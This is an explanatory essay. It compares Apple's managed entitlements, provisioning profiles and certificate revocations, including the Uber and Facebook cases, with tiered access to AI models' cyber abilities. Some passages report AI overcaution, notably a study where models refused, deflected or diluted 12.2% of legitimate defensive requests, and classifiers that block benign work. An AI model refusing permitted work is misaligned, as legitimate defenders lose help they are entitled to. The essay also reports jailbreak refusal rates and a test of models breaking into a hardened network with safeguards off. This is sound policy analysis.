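# Entitlement systems as a model for tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities

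## What an entitlement is, and what tiered access to a model means

An entitlement is a right, written into an app's signed code, to use a particular function of the operating system. Apple uses entitlements to control which parts of iPhones, iPads and Macs other companies' software can use, and Google has a comparable system of permissions on Android. Some entitlements are available to any developer who asks, but Apple grants others case by case, after reviewing who wants them and why. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to restrict some of their large language models' abilities in a similar way. Most customers get a model that refuses a good deal of computer-security work, while security professionals who pass a check get one that refuses less.

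### Why an operating system confines apps

A phone holds messages, photographs and a location history, often gives access to a bank account, and runs dozens of programs from companies its owner knows nothing about. *iOS Application Security* (2024), a set of lecture slides from IAIK at Graz University of Technology, lists two dangers that remain even on a perfectly hardened platform: a malicious app may steal data, and a well-intentioned but insecure app may let an attacker in. Checking the developer's honesty helps only against the first danger, which is a reason to limit what any app could do if it went wrong.

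Apple confines each app to a sandbox. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, every third-party app has its own home directory in a randomly assigned location, and cannot read other apps' files or change the device. These apps run under an account without special privileges, and the partition that holds the operating system is read-only. An app that needs something from outside its own directory has to use a system service. Permissions depend on this arrangement. Since an app can reach the address book only through such a service, the system can check for permission before allowing access.

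Apple also restricts its own software this way. On a traditional Unix system, a program that needs one privileged operation often has to run as "root", the account that can do everything, so an attacker who takes over the program controls the whole machine. Apple's system programs instead carry entitlements for the particular privileged operations they perform. One of these covers memory that is both writable and executable, which is useful to attackers because they can write code into it and then run it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, allows such memory only to a program with an Apple-only entitlement, and even then only through a single request. Apple's browser, Safari, uses such memory to compile the JavaScript in web pages on the fly. Engineers use the term "private entitlement" for one that Apple keeps for its own software and normally refuses to everyone else.

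This system would fail if anyone could edit an app's list of entitlements. Code signing prevents that. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. A device with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this code; changing even one byte makes the check fail. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, Apple verifies the identity of each developer, whether an individual or a business, before issuing the certificate that goes with the key. A signature therefore shows who made the code and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the code is harmless, though Apple regards an identifiable author as a deterrent. Because the entitlements are part of the signed code, adding one afterwards breaks the signature.

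### Three kinds of permission

The word "permission" covers three arrangements on these devices, and they differ in who makes the decision.

The most familiar is the prompt, in which an app requests the phone's location and the user taps yes or no. It makes sense to ask the user, since the data are theirs, but they can judge only the stated purpose. The IAIK slides give the example of people who share their location with a social network to meet others nearby. Those people can't see what the company does with the coordinates afterward.

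Other entitlements are available to any developer. In Xcode, Apple's programming tool, the developer picks a capability from a list and Xcode writes the entitlement into the app, without anyone at Apple reviewing the choice. These entitlements are still useful in two ways. First, they commit the app to a list of functions, so the app cannot use a function it never claimed, even after an attacker takes it over. Second, they can tie a resource to one developer. Apple's *TN3125*, a technical note on signing, gives the example of the keychain, where apps store passwords and keys. An app's claim to a group of keychain items must be backed by a provisioning profile, a file signed by Apple that limits what the app may claim. This stops another developer from impersonating the app to steal its secrets. The note calls such entitlements "restricted" on the Mac, which means that the profile must list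 them, not necessarily that anyone at Apple reviews a request.

Apple's *Request access to managed capabilities* describes services that a developer can enable only after Apple has assigned a managed entitlement to the developer's account. The app must meet specific criteria, and in an organisation only the account holder may submit the request. One such entitlement covers making snapshots, which are frozen copies of the state of a disk. *Requesting Entitlements, Still Broken* quotes Howard Oakley in an update from March 2021. He found that the function for making a snapshot on a Mac requires both superuser rights and a special entitlement, which Apple apparently grants only to carefully managed backup software. People who have full administrative control of their own Mac and write their own program therefore still can't use that function without Apple's approval.

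It can be hard for developers to tell whether an entitlement is managed or open to everyone. On Apple's developer forum, a programmer who wanted to make a remote USB device appear as a local one could not find the entitlement under Xcode's plus button. The programmer typed it in by hand, got an Xcode error saying the profile lacked it, and asked whether it was managed. An app can also need the user's permission as well as Apple's. In one of the forum's *Entitlements* threads, the maker of a remote-support tool for the Mac wrote that Apple had approved the tool's entitlement for continuous screen capture through its request form, but that the tool still needed separate authorisation from the user.

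A permission prompt leaves the decision to the user, who mostly bears the risk. A platform owner has the best case for making the decision itself when a function can harm other people or when the user has no way to judge it. The hazardous abilities of AI models meet this description. The likely victims of a cyberattack, for example, are people other than the attacker, and the attacker's answer to a prompt cannot give their consent.

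### Dual-use capabilities and the safeguards around them

A dual-use capability is one that can be used for both protection and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its owner does not want. The code's owner can use a list of these flaws to repair them. But an attacker can also call the code "my code" in the request, then use the list to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to get in.

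In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported incidents across several sectors in which attackers used AI hacking frameworks that their makers had designed for red teaming, the practice of attacking an organisation with its consent to find its weak points. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers commonly ran these frameworks on cheap open models or through illegal resellers of access, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on access controls.

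Developers put two main barriers between ordinary users and the harmful side of such abilities. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test using jailbreaks, unusual prompts devised to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because refusal training still misses some requests, developers add a second barrier, the safeguard classifier, which is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. OpenAI also searches past activity for signs of abuse.

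A classifier needs a boundary, and Anthropic has published the one it intended for its model Claude Fable 5. It sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which offer far more to attackers than to defenders;
- high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) and writing exploits;
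- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign work, such as analysing logs or installing patches.

In this scheme, fixing a flaw that somebody has already identified counts as benign. Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other models or tools can also find it, and high-risk if no other widely available model can easily find it. Anthropic aimed to block the high-risk work, but the same request can become low-risk as other models improve.

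Anthropic also deliberately blocked many low-risk and some benign requests as a "safety margin" against harmful ones that might otherwise get through, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This hinders defenders such as penetration testers, whose daily work is high-risk dual use. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", but the text that the classifier checks contains neither fact.

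A user who supplies the missing fact may still be refused. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused, deflected or watered down their help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for hardening a system and 34.3% for analysing malware, two of the more urgent jobs during an attack. It was 30.5% for requests with words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% for the rest. Requests in which the user claimed to be on the "blue team", the defenders' side, were refused more often than those without any such claim (21.8% against 11.6%).

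People who mention their authorisation may be making more sensitive requests. To partly control for this, Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to drop the claim, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers make them too. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The underlying problem remains, though, and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. An attacker can easily type the same claim into a chat, so a model that accepted it would be easy to fool. For authorisation to count, somebody has to establish it outside the conversation.

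### Access tiers

An access tier is a level of access to a model with its own entry conditions and its own, looser safeguards. The developer first checks the applicant, then adjusts the refusals and classifiers for that account. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes moving from one tier to another. Anthropic's coding tool blocked a request with an error message that linked to an application form, and a few days after registering, Helton had approval for "dual-use cybersecurity activities".

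An early version of tiered access was close to all-or-nothing. Anthropic said in a safeguards plan that it let some users work with models without classifier restrictions on their output, after staff had reviewed each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has finer gradations, with three tiers, and even the highest forbids some uses, including denial-of-service attacks and extortion.

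Tiered access resembles a managed entitlement in that an identified party asks for a specific power that others do not get, and the platform owner decides whether to grant it. A tier is less definite than an entitlement, which an app either has or lacks. The tier shifts a boundary that a classifier estimates, and Anthropic tells approved customers to expect that the classifier will still sometimes block work their tier allows.

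A test in December 2026 showed more clearly how much power lies behind that boundary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, switched off the cyber safeguards of two OpenAI models and set them against a simulated company network with solid defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run. A model had first finished an earlier, weakly defended AISI test network only that April, in three of ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. But Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, points out that no human or AI responders were on duty and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended.

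### Four questions for every case

A gatekeeper is anyone who decides who receives a capability that others depend on, whether that capability is a disk snapshot or a working exploit. The same four questions apply to each phone and AI regime below.

When someone asks for access, the gatekeeper can vet a person, a company, a particular app or a stated purpose, and confirming each is a very different task. Apple verifies every developer's identity but considers the purpose only for some entitlements.

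The gatekeeper needs a way to check what happens after it grants access, because an honest applicant may later change their intentions, lose a password or pass the capability on. Onward use, meaning use by or on behalf of someone the gatekeeper never vetted, is a particular worry with AI models because a security firm that has access normally works for clients.

Revocation can apply to one user, one app or a whole organisation. A gatekeeper that can only revoke a whole organisation's access may hesitate to act at all, because users who did nothing wrong would also lose their tools.

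Apple, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies that sell their own products, and they sometimes compete with the developers who apply to them for access. A developer they turn down may have no one else to ask unless a court, regulator or government can overrule the decision.

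## Apple's managed entitlements: request, approval and enforcement

Family Controls is one of the entitlements that Apple grants case by case. An app that has it can enforce parental controls on an iPhone, for example by blocking other apps. Besides Apple's approval, the app needs authorisation on the device, either from a parent or guardian or from users who want to block their own distractions. According to Apple, if a parent or guardian has authorised the app, the user can't sign out of iCloud while the authorisation lasts. Because such an app can shut people out of parts of their own phone, there is good reason to check who requests the entitlement.

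### From request to approval

Developers can start work on such an app before Apple has approved anything. They pick Family Controls from the list in Xcode, which sets the key `com.apple.developer.family-controls` to true in the app's entitlements file. According to Apple's *Configuring Family Controls*, membership of Apple's developer programme covers using the entitlement during development. Developers need separate approval to distribute the app through the App Store or TestFlight, Apple's service for testing unfinished apps.

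The account holder makes the request on Apple's developer website by selecting the app's identifier (its App ID), opening the Capability Requests tab, finding Family Controls and filling in a form. Apple advises applicants to read the criteria first, since it judges each request by them. Many parental-control apps include extensions, small companion programs that do jobs such as monitoring device use, and Apple tells developers to submit the same request for these. The Capability Requests tab dates from June 2025. According to Apple's *Developer account updates* (2025), applicants can also use it to follow the status of a request and read any notes from Apple.

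The criteria depend on the entitlement. One entitlement lets an app become the phone's default email program. The makers of Newton Mail list its four published requirements on Apple's developer forum. The app must declare that it handles email links, open a pre-addressed draft when someone taps one, send to any recipient and receive from any sender. Anyone can check these by trying the app. The conditions for CarPlay, which puts apps on a car's screen, are about safety. AppleInsider's *AI agents are coming to CarPlay but they're not getting the keys* describes a category for voice-based AI assistants, whose developers must limit how many layers of screens a driver can open.

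A request can cover only a single piece of hardware. In October 2026, the maker of rewindDV, a Mac app for saving recordings from old tape cameras, asked for permission to write a driver for one controller chip. The developer identified the chip by its vendor and device numbers and stressed that the request covered only that pair.

When Apple approves a request, it assigns the entitlement to the developer's account, but existing copies of the app don't change. Apple's *Provisioning with capabilities* explains that new provisioning profiles for the App ID include the entitlement. The developer therefore has to generate a new profile and sign the app again with it. The approval may cover only some ways of distributing the app, such as development or "ad hoc" distribution to a list of registered devices.

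Until sometime in 2026, an approval for Family Controls applied to particular App IDs. In the forum thread *Provisioning profile missing com.apple.developer.family-controls entitlement despite approved capability*, an Apple support engineer named Quinn found that a request Apple approved on 15 March 2026 covered four App IDs, one for the app and three for its extensions. Quinn said Apple had since begun enabling the entitlement for a developer's whole team.

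The new rule saves paperwork, but it also means that Apple in effect approves the developer rather than each app. A developer with an approved parental-control app used to need another approval for a second app. Now the developer can use the entitlement in the second app without another request, and ordinary App Store review is Apple's main remaining chance to notice if that app uses it quite differently.

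### The five questions in a provisioning profile

Apple's devices, except the Mac, run other companies' code only with Apple's authorisation, which Apple gives through a provisioning profile. In technical note TN3125, Apple describes a profile as combining the answers to five questions and shows where each answer appears in a sample profile.

| Question | What the profile contains | In Apple's sample |
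|---|---|---|
| Who may sign the app? | The certificates of the permitted developers | A certificate valid from April 2021 to April 2022 |
| What may they sign? | An App ID | `SKMME9E2Y8.com.example.apple-samplecode.ProfileExplainer` |
| Where may the app run? | The identifiers of particular devices | The identifier of a test device |
| When may it run? | An expiry date | 23 July 2022 |
| How may Apple's system entitle it? | A list of permitted entitlements | Four entitlements, one of them for groups of keychain items |

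Apple signs the finished profile, so a developer cannot add an entitlement to it or change the expiry date without breaking the signature. When someone launches the app, the device checks Apple's signature on the profile, then checks the app against the five answers. Even an app with the right entitlement will not run if the profile does not list the phone or has expired.

Some profiles are less restrictive than the sample. If a profile's App ID ends with an asterisk, the profile covers every app whose identifier starts with the text before the asterisk. Profiles for in-house apps, which organisations sign with an enterprise certificate, apply to all devices. So do Developer ID profiles, which are for Mac software that developers distribute themselves.

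How long a profile lasts depends on its type, but it is typically a year at most. Developer ID profiles are the exception and expire far in the future. Developers using the other types have to return to Apple regularly, which gives Apple a chance to reconsider without having to accuse them of wrongdoing.

### Permitted entitlements and claimed entitlements

The entitlements in a profile form an allowlist of what the app may claim. The app's actual claims are in its code signature. iOS requires every claim to appear on the allowlist, but an app need not claim everything on it.

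Apple's sample shows both halves of this rule. The profile allows any group of keychain items whose name starts with the developer's prefix, `SKMME9E2Y8.`, and also the group `com.apple.token`. The sample app claims two groups with the prefix, one for itself and one for sharing, so iOS lets it run. The app doesn't claim `com.apple.token`, so it doesn't get that group, even though the profile allows it. If the app had claimed a group with another developer's prefix, iOS would have refused to run it.

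A parental-control app that has Apple's approval but doesn't claim the entitlement will run but cannot block anything. If the developer claims the entitlement without approval, the provisioning profile doesn't match the app, and Xcode normally reports an error before the app reaches customers.

Keeping the two lists separate limits what an attacker gains by taking over an app, because Apple can approve a broad set of powers for a team while each app claims only the few it needs. This benefit depends on the developer's restraint. Apple's rule only stops an app from claiming powers outside its profile, so if the profile permits more than the app needs, the app can claim the excess too.

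An app's entitlements are checked twice. Fratric (2023), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, describes a first check, before the app runs, that its entitlements are a subset of those in the profile. Later, when the running app attempts a sensitive action, the operating system checks that it has the entitlement for that action. Some kernel functions require an entitlement even from a program running as root. The second check doesn't use the profile, because it relies on the first check to have caught any entitlement the app shouldn't have.

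### The App Store's signature and the problem of withdrawal

To distribute an app through the App Store, the developer signs it and uploads it with its provisioning profile. Apple's servers verify the signature and the profile. Apple's *Using the latest code signature format* explains that the servers then sign the app again with an Apple identity before anyone can download it. The copy customers download contains no provisioning profile. Because Apple has already checked the app, each phone doesn't have to repeat those checks.

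This is efficient, but it makes an entitlement harder to take back. A copy with its own profile stops working when the profile expires. If Apple declined to issue the next profile, most such copies would lose the entitlement within about a year. A copy from the App Store has no profile, so there is no expiry date and no allowlist for the phone to check. Its entitlements are part of a signature that Apple made.

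Removing the grant from a developer's account should therefore keep the entitlement out of the next update but leave installed copies unchanged. To remove the function from those copies, Apple would have to act against the whole app or change how the operating system treats that entitlement. Either step would be much broader than the original grant, which covered one function and, at least under the older practice, one app.

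Apple's rules on signing certificates fit this reading. If a certificate for App Store distribution expires or Apple revokes it, Apple says the developer's existing apps in the store will be unaffected as long as their membership is valid, but the developer can't upload new apps or updates signed with that certificate. Wallet passes differ in that those already on people's phones survive the expiry of their certificate but stop working properly if Apple revokes it. So Apple can use revocation to affect things that customers have already installed, and has done so where it wanted to. In-house apps are another case, since a device needs Apple's confirmation the first time it launches one.

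Newton Mail shows what a withdrawal looks like to a developer, although this one was probably an accident. The app had been able to serve as the default mail program since iOS 14, and its App Store profile from January 2024 contained the entitlement. In 2026 automatic signing failed because Apple's system could no longer find the entitlement, and Apple's support staff confirmed that the makers did not currently have it. The makers blame Apple's move of older grants into its newer system of managed capabilities. They discovered the problem when they could not build the app, which is how a developer would be expected to first notice this sort of withdrawal.

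A competitor, Canary Mail, found that its entitlement had disappeared from Apple's web pages for the app and that Apple's cloud build service rejected it. Yet the company still had a signed profile, valid until June 2027, that included the entitlement. The forum post does not make clear whether Apple still considered the grant active. Either way, the profile no longer matched the record in Apple's account system, and someone who checked only the account page would have concluded that Canary Mail had no such permission.

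### How vetting works in practice

Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from developers asking for help. Developers who are approved promptly have little reason to post, so forum threads over-represent problems. The threads are good evidence that a particular failure occurs, but they don't reliably show how often.

Developers are often surprised that permission to develop an app doesn't include permission to release it. In *Family Controls entitlement missing from Distribution Provisioning Profile*, the developer of a study app reports that blocking distracting apps worked on a real device, but that they ran into trouble preparing a version for the App Store. An Apple engineer confirmed that this needed a separate approval. Codemagic, which builds apps for developers on its own servers, warns in *Why does my build fail* (2026) that Apple's first approval for CarPlay may also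 cover only development, in which case developers must ask explicitly for distribution.

The split is a sensible way to manage risk. A development build runs on only a few listed devices, so a bad actor can't do much with it, and Apple can concentrate on software that will reach the public. But developers may finish a product before they know whether Apple will let them ship it. One team on the forum had spent nearly two years on software that lets a Mac use a network disk as if it were a local one. They said the code was essentially complete, but they couldn't load and test its central component without the entitlement.

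Waiting times vary widely. In *Family Controls (Distribution) entitlement*, Baker_build reports four approvals in about a day, the quickest case they had seen online. In *Family Controls (Distribution)* (2026), the maker of a Brazilian app reports that two requests filed on 6 May were still marked "Submitted" after ten days. Codemagic tells its customers that a first CarPlay request can take more than 30 days. Requests for driver entitlements seem to take longer. The two original requests for rewindDV had been pending for nine weeks when its maker filed a third.

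*Requesting Entitlements* (2019) collects similar complaints from the year Apple introduced DriverKit, its system for writing drivers. Felix Schwarz had waited 26 days for an answer about DriverKit, and Timo Hetzel had asked for CarPlay access about five years earlier. Apple eventually granted Robbie Trencheny an entitlement for critical alerts but sent no notice, and Trencheny discovered it only by clicking around in the certificates area. The status page Apple added in 2025 addresses the lack of notice in principle, but it does little for a developer whose request has been marked "Submitted" since the spring.

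Apple sometimes approves an entitlement without the approval taking effect. On 25 June, Apple's support staff told the network-disk team in writing that it had both of the entitlements it had requested. The website showed one as assigned but listed the other, which the team needed, as never requested. In the thread where Quinn explained the team-wide rule, the developer's new profile also lacked the approved entitlement, although Apple's internal record looked correct. The developer may have caused part of that problem, because their entitlements file gave the key a different value from the one in Apple's instructions.

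The change to team-wide grants also caused confusion. Sidebottom (2026), in *FamilyControls Distribution entitlement*, describes waiting more than three weeks for approval of two extensions to an app that Apple had already approved. Apple eventually replied that the existing grant covered the whole team, including the extensions.

In a more worrying case, from August 2026, Apple approved a web-filtering configuration for an app but attached it to an old individual account that the developer could no longer access. Support staff said they couldn't transfer it, and when the developer applied again from the right account, the website rejected the request as a duplicate. The developer was left without the permission, which remained active on an account nobody was managing. If someone else had gained control of that account, Apple would have seen nothing wrong in its records.

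The threads contain very little information about how Apple reaches its decisions. Morse Micro, a maker of Wi-Fi chips, applied on 7 August 2026 for the entitlements it needed to distribute a driver. Support staff asked for the account holder to repeat the request, which they did on 21 September, and in October support staff asked for the same thing again. According to the company, nobody at Apple had requested further information about the product or explained the delay. The request seems to have been waiting in a queue rather than under investigation, but an applicant has no way to tell. Outsiders also can't judge whether the vetting catches dishonest applicants, who are unlikely to post about being rejected and especially unlikely to post about being approved.

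### Psychic Paper and the move to a single format

This vetting is useful only if the operating system correctly reads an app's entitlements. In May 2020 a researcher known as Siguza published a flaw, nicknamed Psychic Paper, that could make the system misread them. Apple stored entitlements as XML, a text format, and different parts of the system read it with different programs, called parsers. There were four parsers, according to Fratric. They agreed on well-formed files but could disagree on slightly irregular ones.

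The disagreement mattered because the system used different parsers for its two checks. Before launch, one parser could miss an entitlement in the file, so the system had nothing to compare with the allowlist and let the app pass. When the app later attempted something sensitive, another parser found the entitlement and the system honoured it. An app could therefore obtain both managed and private entitlements that Apple had never granted it, without anyone submitting a request or stealing a key. Schneier on Security's *iOS XML Bug* (2020) reports that Siguza's demonstration gave an app access to the entire file system.

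Apple fixed the flaw in a test version of iOS 13.5 by adding a fifth parser, as Fratric notes. In its security notes for the finished release, Apple (2020) also lists a flaw through which an app "may be able to use arbitrary entitlements", and credits another researcher, Linus Henze. The notes don't mention Psychic Paper, so this may have been a different flaw with the same effect.

Apple made a more thorough change in iOS 15, which requires entitlements in a binary format called DER (Distinguished Encoding Rules). DER is designed to give any piece of data exactly one valid encoding, so two parsers are much less likely to interpret the same file differently. Apps signed in the old format no longer launch. Fratric thinks Apple very likely made the switch at least partly to prevent another vulnerability like Psychic Paper.

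Apple replaced the collection of parsers with a single software library, but this did not entirely solve the problem. Fratric examined the library and told colleagues it contained no vulnerabilities, but then found one. Different routines in the library followed slightly different rules when processing the same entitlements, so the check against the profile and the check at the moment of use could again produce different results. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 15.7.2 and also tightened the code in iOS 16, where the flaw did not appear to be exploitable.

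## Apple's special grants to Uber and Facebook

Apple itself granted Uber and Facebook their special access, whereas flaws like Psychic Paper gave apps powers that Apple had never approved. Uber had a private entitlement, of the kind Apple normally keeps for its own software. Facebook had an enterprise certificate, which lets an organisation install its own apps on its employees' devices without App Store review. The phones enforced both grants correctly. The problems came from the terms of the grants and from how little Apple knew about their use.

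### Uber's private entitlement

Private entitlements have names that begin with `com.apple.private`. According to Leswing, in *Apple Gave Uber's App 'Unprecedented' Access to a Secret Backdoor*, Apple rejects other companies' apps if it finds them using one. Uber's app was an exception. Gizmodo's *Researchers: Uber's iOS App Had Secret Permissions* reports that the entitlement `com.apple.private.allow-explicit-graphics-priority` appeared in the app around the launch of the first Apple Watch in 2015. Uber says early watches could not draw its maps on their own, so the phone drew each map and sent it to the watch.

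Apple had given developers about four months to get their apps ready for the Apple Watch, and one of its vice-presidents demonstrated Uber's app on stage in March 2015. Gizmodo guessed that Apple might have made the exception to help Uber meet the deadline, but Apple did not comment.

The entitlement gave the app far more access than map drawing requires. Luca Todesco, a researcher who works on removing Apple's restrictions from iPhones, told Gizmodo that it gave full control of the framebuffer, the memory that holds the colour of every pixel on the screen. An app that can read this memory can record whatever the phone displays, including passwords. The Next Web's *Uber app can secretly record your iPhone screen* (2017) reports that Todesco compared this access to letting a developer log a user's keystrokes. The access worked even when Uber's app was in the background and the screen might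 show a bank account or, as Gizmodo points out, the app of Uber's competitor Lyft. Gizmodo also notes that Apple may have limited the entitlement to data inside Uber's own app, which would have made the danger much smaller.

Uber was an odd company to trust with this entitlement, because Apple seems to have granted it at around the time it caught Uber abusing other functions. Leswing recounts a New York Times report that Uber had used internal Apple functions to recognise individual iPhones even after their owners had wiped them. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, reportedly summoned Uber's Travis Kalanick in early 2015 and threatened to remove the app from the App Store. Leswing thinks senior managers probably had to approve the grant. If so, the decision bypassed the forms and queues that other developers face, and Uber's value as a launch partner may have counted for more than its record.

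Uber says that only version 8.2 of its app used the entitlement, and that a later Apple update made it unnecessary by fixing the watch's memory problem. But the entitlement was still in the app in October 2017, about two and a half years after the launch. It was a risk even when unused, because an attacker who broke into Uber's systems might have found a use for it. Uber would have had to do some work to remove it and lost nothing by leaving it in.

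Apple had a chance to notice the entitlement each time it signed an App Store release that carried it. If Uber's provisioning profiles had the usual one-year limit, Apple must also have issued new ones in 2016 and 2017 that still allowed the entitlement. An expiry date therefore does little good unless someone checks at renewal whether the original reason still applies, and nobody seems to have done so in Uber's case.

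### How an outsider found the grant

Will Strafach, a security researcher who ran Sudo Security Group, discovered the entitlement by examining Uber's published app. He could do this because an app's entitlements are in the signed code that every customer downloads. Apple can keep its reasons for a grant secret, but it can't easily hide the grant from someone who knows how to inspect the code.

Strafach then checked whether other companies had the same privilege. He told Leswing that he had compared tens of thousands of App Store apps in a dataset his company had built, and that Uber's was the only non-Apple app with this entitlement. Another person, whom Leswing does not name, found no private entitlements of any kind in the rest of the 200 most popular free apps. These checks make it likely that such exceptions were rare, but they don't rule out others, since Strafach looked for only one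 entitlement and the other search covered only 200 apps.

He also looked for signs that Uber had used the entitlement maliciously and found none. Their absence is weaker evidence than his discovery of the grant itself, because the entitlement appears in every copy of the app, while a recording made on particular phones in 2015 might leave no trace in the 2017 version. Uber said it had used the tool only to draw maps and was working with Apple to remove it.

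Few users would have discovered this themselves. *Apple Granted Uber a Background Screen Recording Entitlement* (2017), a blog post that collects developers' reactions, quotes Daniel Jalkut's complaint that Apple consults an app's list of entitlements when deciding whether to accept it, but doesn't make the list easily available to the people whose security depends on it. The post's author had believed that App Store apps could not do certain things without a prompt, and doubted that Apple's reviewers could police how Uber used its access. If Apple had published the list in readable form, people might have raised that question two years earlier, though the list would not have settled it.

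### Facebook's enterprise certificate

An enterprise certificate only removes the App Store's check and doesn't unlock any particular function of the phone. Because the profiles for in-house apps cover all devices, a phone can't distinguish an employee from a member of the public.

The restriction to employees exists only in a contract, so Apple has to rely on the company to follow it. In the current version, Apple (2025) forbids companies to make in-house apps available to third parties, with some exceptions. A carmaker may share its apps with authorised dealerships, and a hospital with referring physicians. Contract staff may use the apps if they have access to the company's private networks or secured buildings, but gig workers may not. Customers may try an app only under an employee's direct supervision.

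MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* reports that from 2016 Facebook paid teenagers and adults $20 a month to install an app called Facebook Research. The app collected data about what people did on their phones, and Facebook distributed it with its enterprise certificate. It resembled Onavo Protect, an earlier Facebook app that routed a phone's traffic through the company's servers. Apple forced Onavo out of the App Store in August 2018. The paid Research programme had started about two years before that ban, although some accounts present the app as a way around it.

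Participants gave Facebook unusually deep access to their phones. They had to install a "trusted" root certificate from Facebook, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls an extraordinary measure. Phones use root certificates to decide which websites are genuine. A company that carries a phone's traffic and has its own root certificate on the phone can pose as other sites and read much of what encryption would otherwise hide. Strafach, who examined this app too, described the access as nearly limitless.

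Facebook defended the app in a memo to staff, which Business Insider's *Facebook defends paying people to monitor them through its controversial app* reproduces in full. The memo said that participants knew Facebook was behind the research, agreed to it and could leave at any time. It also said that the app recorded things like viewing time and the length of messages but not their content, and ignored anything shared through financial or health apps. But AppleInsider's *Facebook's defunct Research app gleaned private data from 187,000 users* quotes a spokesperson who later said the company had not reviewed all the data to see whether it included health or financial information, and had since deleted it.

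Apple objected to the app's distribution, not its data collection, so informed consent from every participant would not have answered the objection. Naked Security's *Facebook got 187,000 users' data with snoopy VPN app* (2019) notes that the app may also have captured data from participants' friends, who had not consented. The total of 187,000 comes from a letter Facebook sent to a US senator. Of these users, 31,000 were in the United States, including 4,300 teenagers, and the rest were in India. Facebook had said in January that under 5% of participants were teenagers. The share was about 14% among US users, so the earlier figure can be right only if it included India.

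This is a clear case of onward use. Apple had approved Facebook, but the people running the app were participants recruited by two market-research firms that Facebook had hired. A more thorough identity check would have made no difference, because Facebook had not misrepresented who it was. Apple told lawmakers that it knew when the app's provisioning profile was created (19 April 2017) but not how many devices were running the app.

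### One certificate for every internal app

The news site TechCrunch exposed the programme on 29 January 2019, and Apple revoked Facebook's certificate the next day. Apple said that Facebook had clearly breached its agreement and that any developer who distributed apps to consumers this way would lose its certificate.

Facebook had signed its internal apps with the same certificate, so they stopped working too. TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook's Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* reports that employees could not check transport, test unreleased software or order lunch. Bloomberg's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019) adds email and office communications. Facebook's public apps kept working because the App Store copies carry Apple's signature, but Bloomberg reported that the loss of testing tools could delay new versions.

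The damage spread this far because Apple's validity check applies to the certificate used to sign in-house apps, so it can't reject one app and accept another signed with the same key. According to Apple's deployment guide, an iPhone checks the certificate with an Apple server when someone first opens an in-house app. The guide warns companies that revoking a certificate invalidates every app they have signed with it and should be a last resort. Revocation can also be slow to take effect. Under the current rules, a phone keeps the server's response for three to seven days and doesn't check again until that period has passed and the phone has restarted.

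Such a blunt penalty has some merit, because Facebook was ending the Research app on iPhones anyway and revoking permission for that app alone would have had almost no effect. Strafach told Bloomberg that the company would now suffer real consequences "for the first time in a while". But most of the people who lost their tools had nothing to do with the research programme, and Apple soon relented, agreeing to a new certificate by Thursday. Facebook still had to rebuild a few dozen apps, starting with the most important, and employees had to reinstall them.

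The same thing happened to Google, but over a shorter period. Google had used an enterprise certificate to distribute Screenwise Meter to the public, an app from 2012 that monitored how people used their devices in exchange for gift cards. After the reports about Facebook, Google disabled the app and apologised, but VentureBeat's *Google is working with Apple to restore internal iOS apps* (2019) reports that Apple revoked the certificate anyway. Google's staff lost test versions of Gmail and Google Maps, as well as apps for company buses and cafés, according to Android Authority. AppleInsider's *Apple restores Google enterprise developer certificate after five-hour ban* reports that Apple restored the certificate about five hours later.

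By the time Apple acted against Google, the offending app was already disabled. The revocation could therefore only punish Google or deter others, and it lasted five hours, a light punishment for a programme that had run that long. *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (Meyer, 2019) found it unclear why Apple had relented so quickly. One plausible reason is that it is hard to keep stopping thousands of people from doing their jobs once the original offence is over. Apple had no milder option that would have kept some pressure on Facebook without disabling the bus timetables.

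### Gambling apps, pirates and spyware

Facebook and Google were at least easy to identify and had a lot to lose. In February 2019 it became clear that neither was true of many other holders of enterprise certificates. MacRumors (2019) reports that TechCrunch downloaded and verified 12 pornography apps and 12 real-money gambling apps that used these certificates to reach the public. Apple did not allow either kind in the App Store.

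The same article describes how Apple checked companies when they enrolled. Applicants paid $299 and filled in an online form, in which they pledged to build apps only for employees and confirmed that they had the legal authority to register the business. The form also asked for a D-U-N-S number, a standard business identifier that anyone could look up with Apple's own tool. The Register (2019) reports that rogue developers could apparently use a legitimate company's number and confirm it by telephone. So the process established that a business existed, but often not that the applicant belonged to it, and Apple relied on the applicant's promise that the apps would be only for employees.

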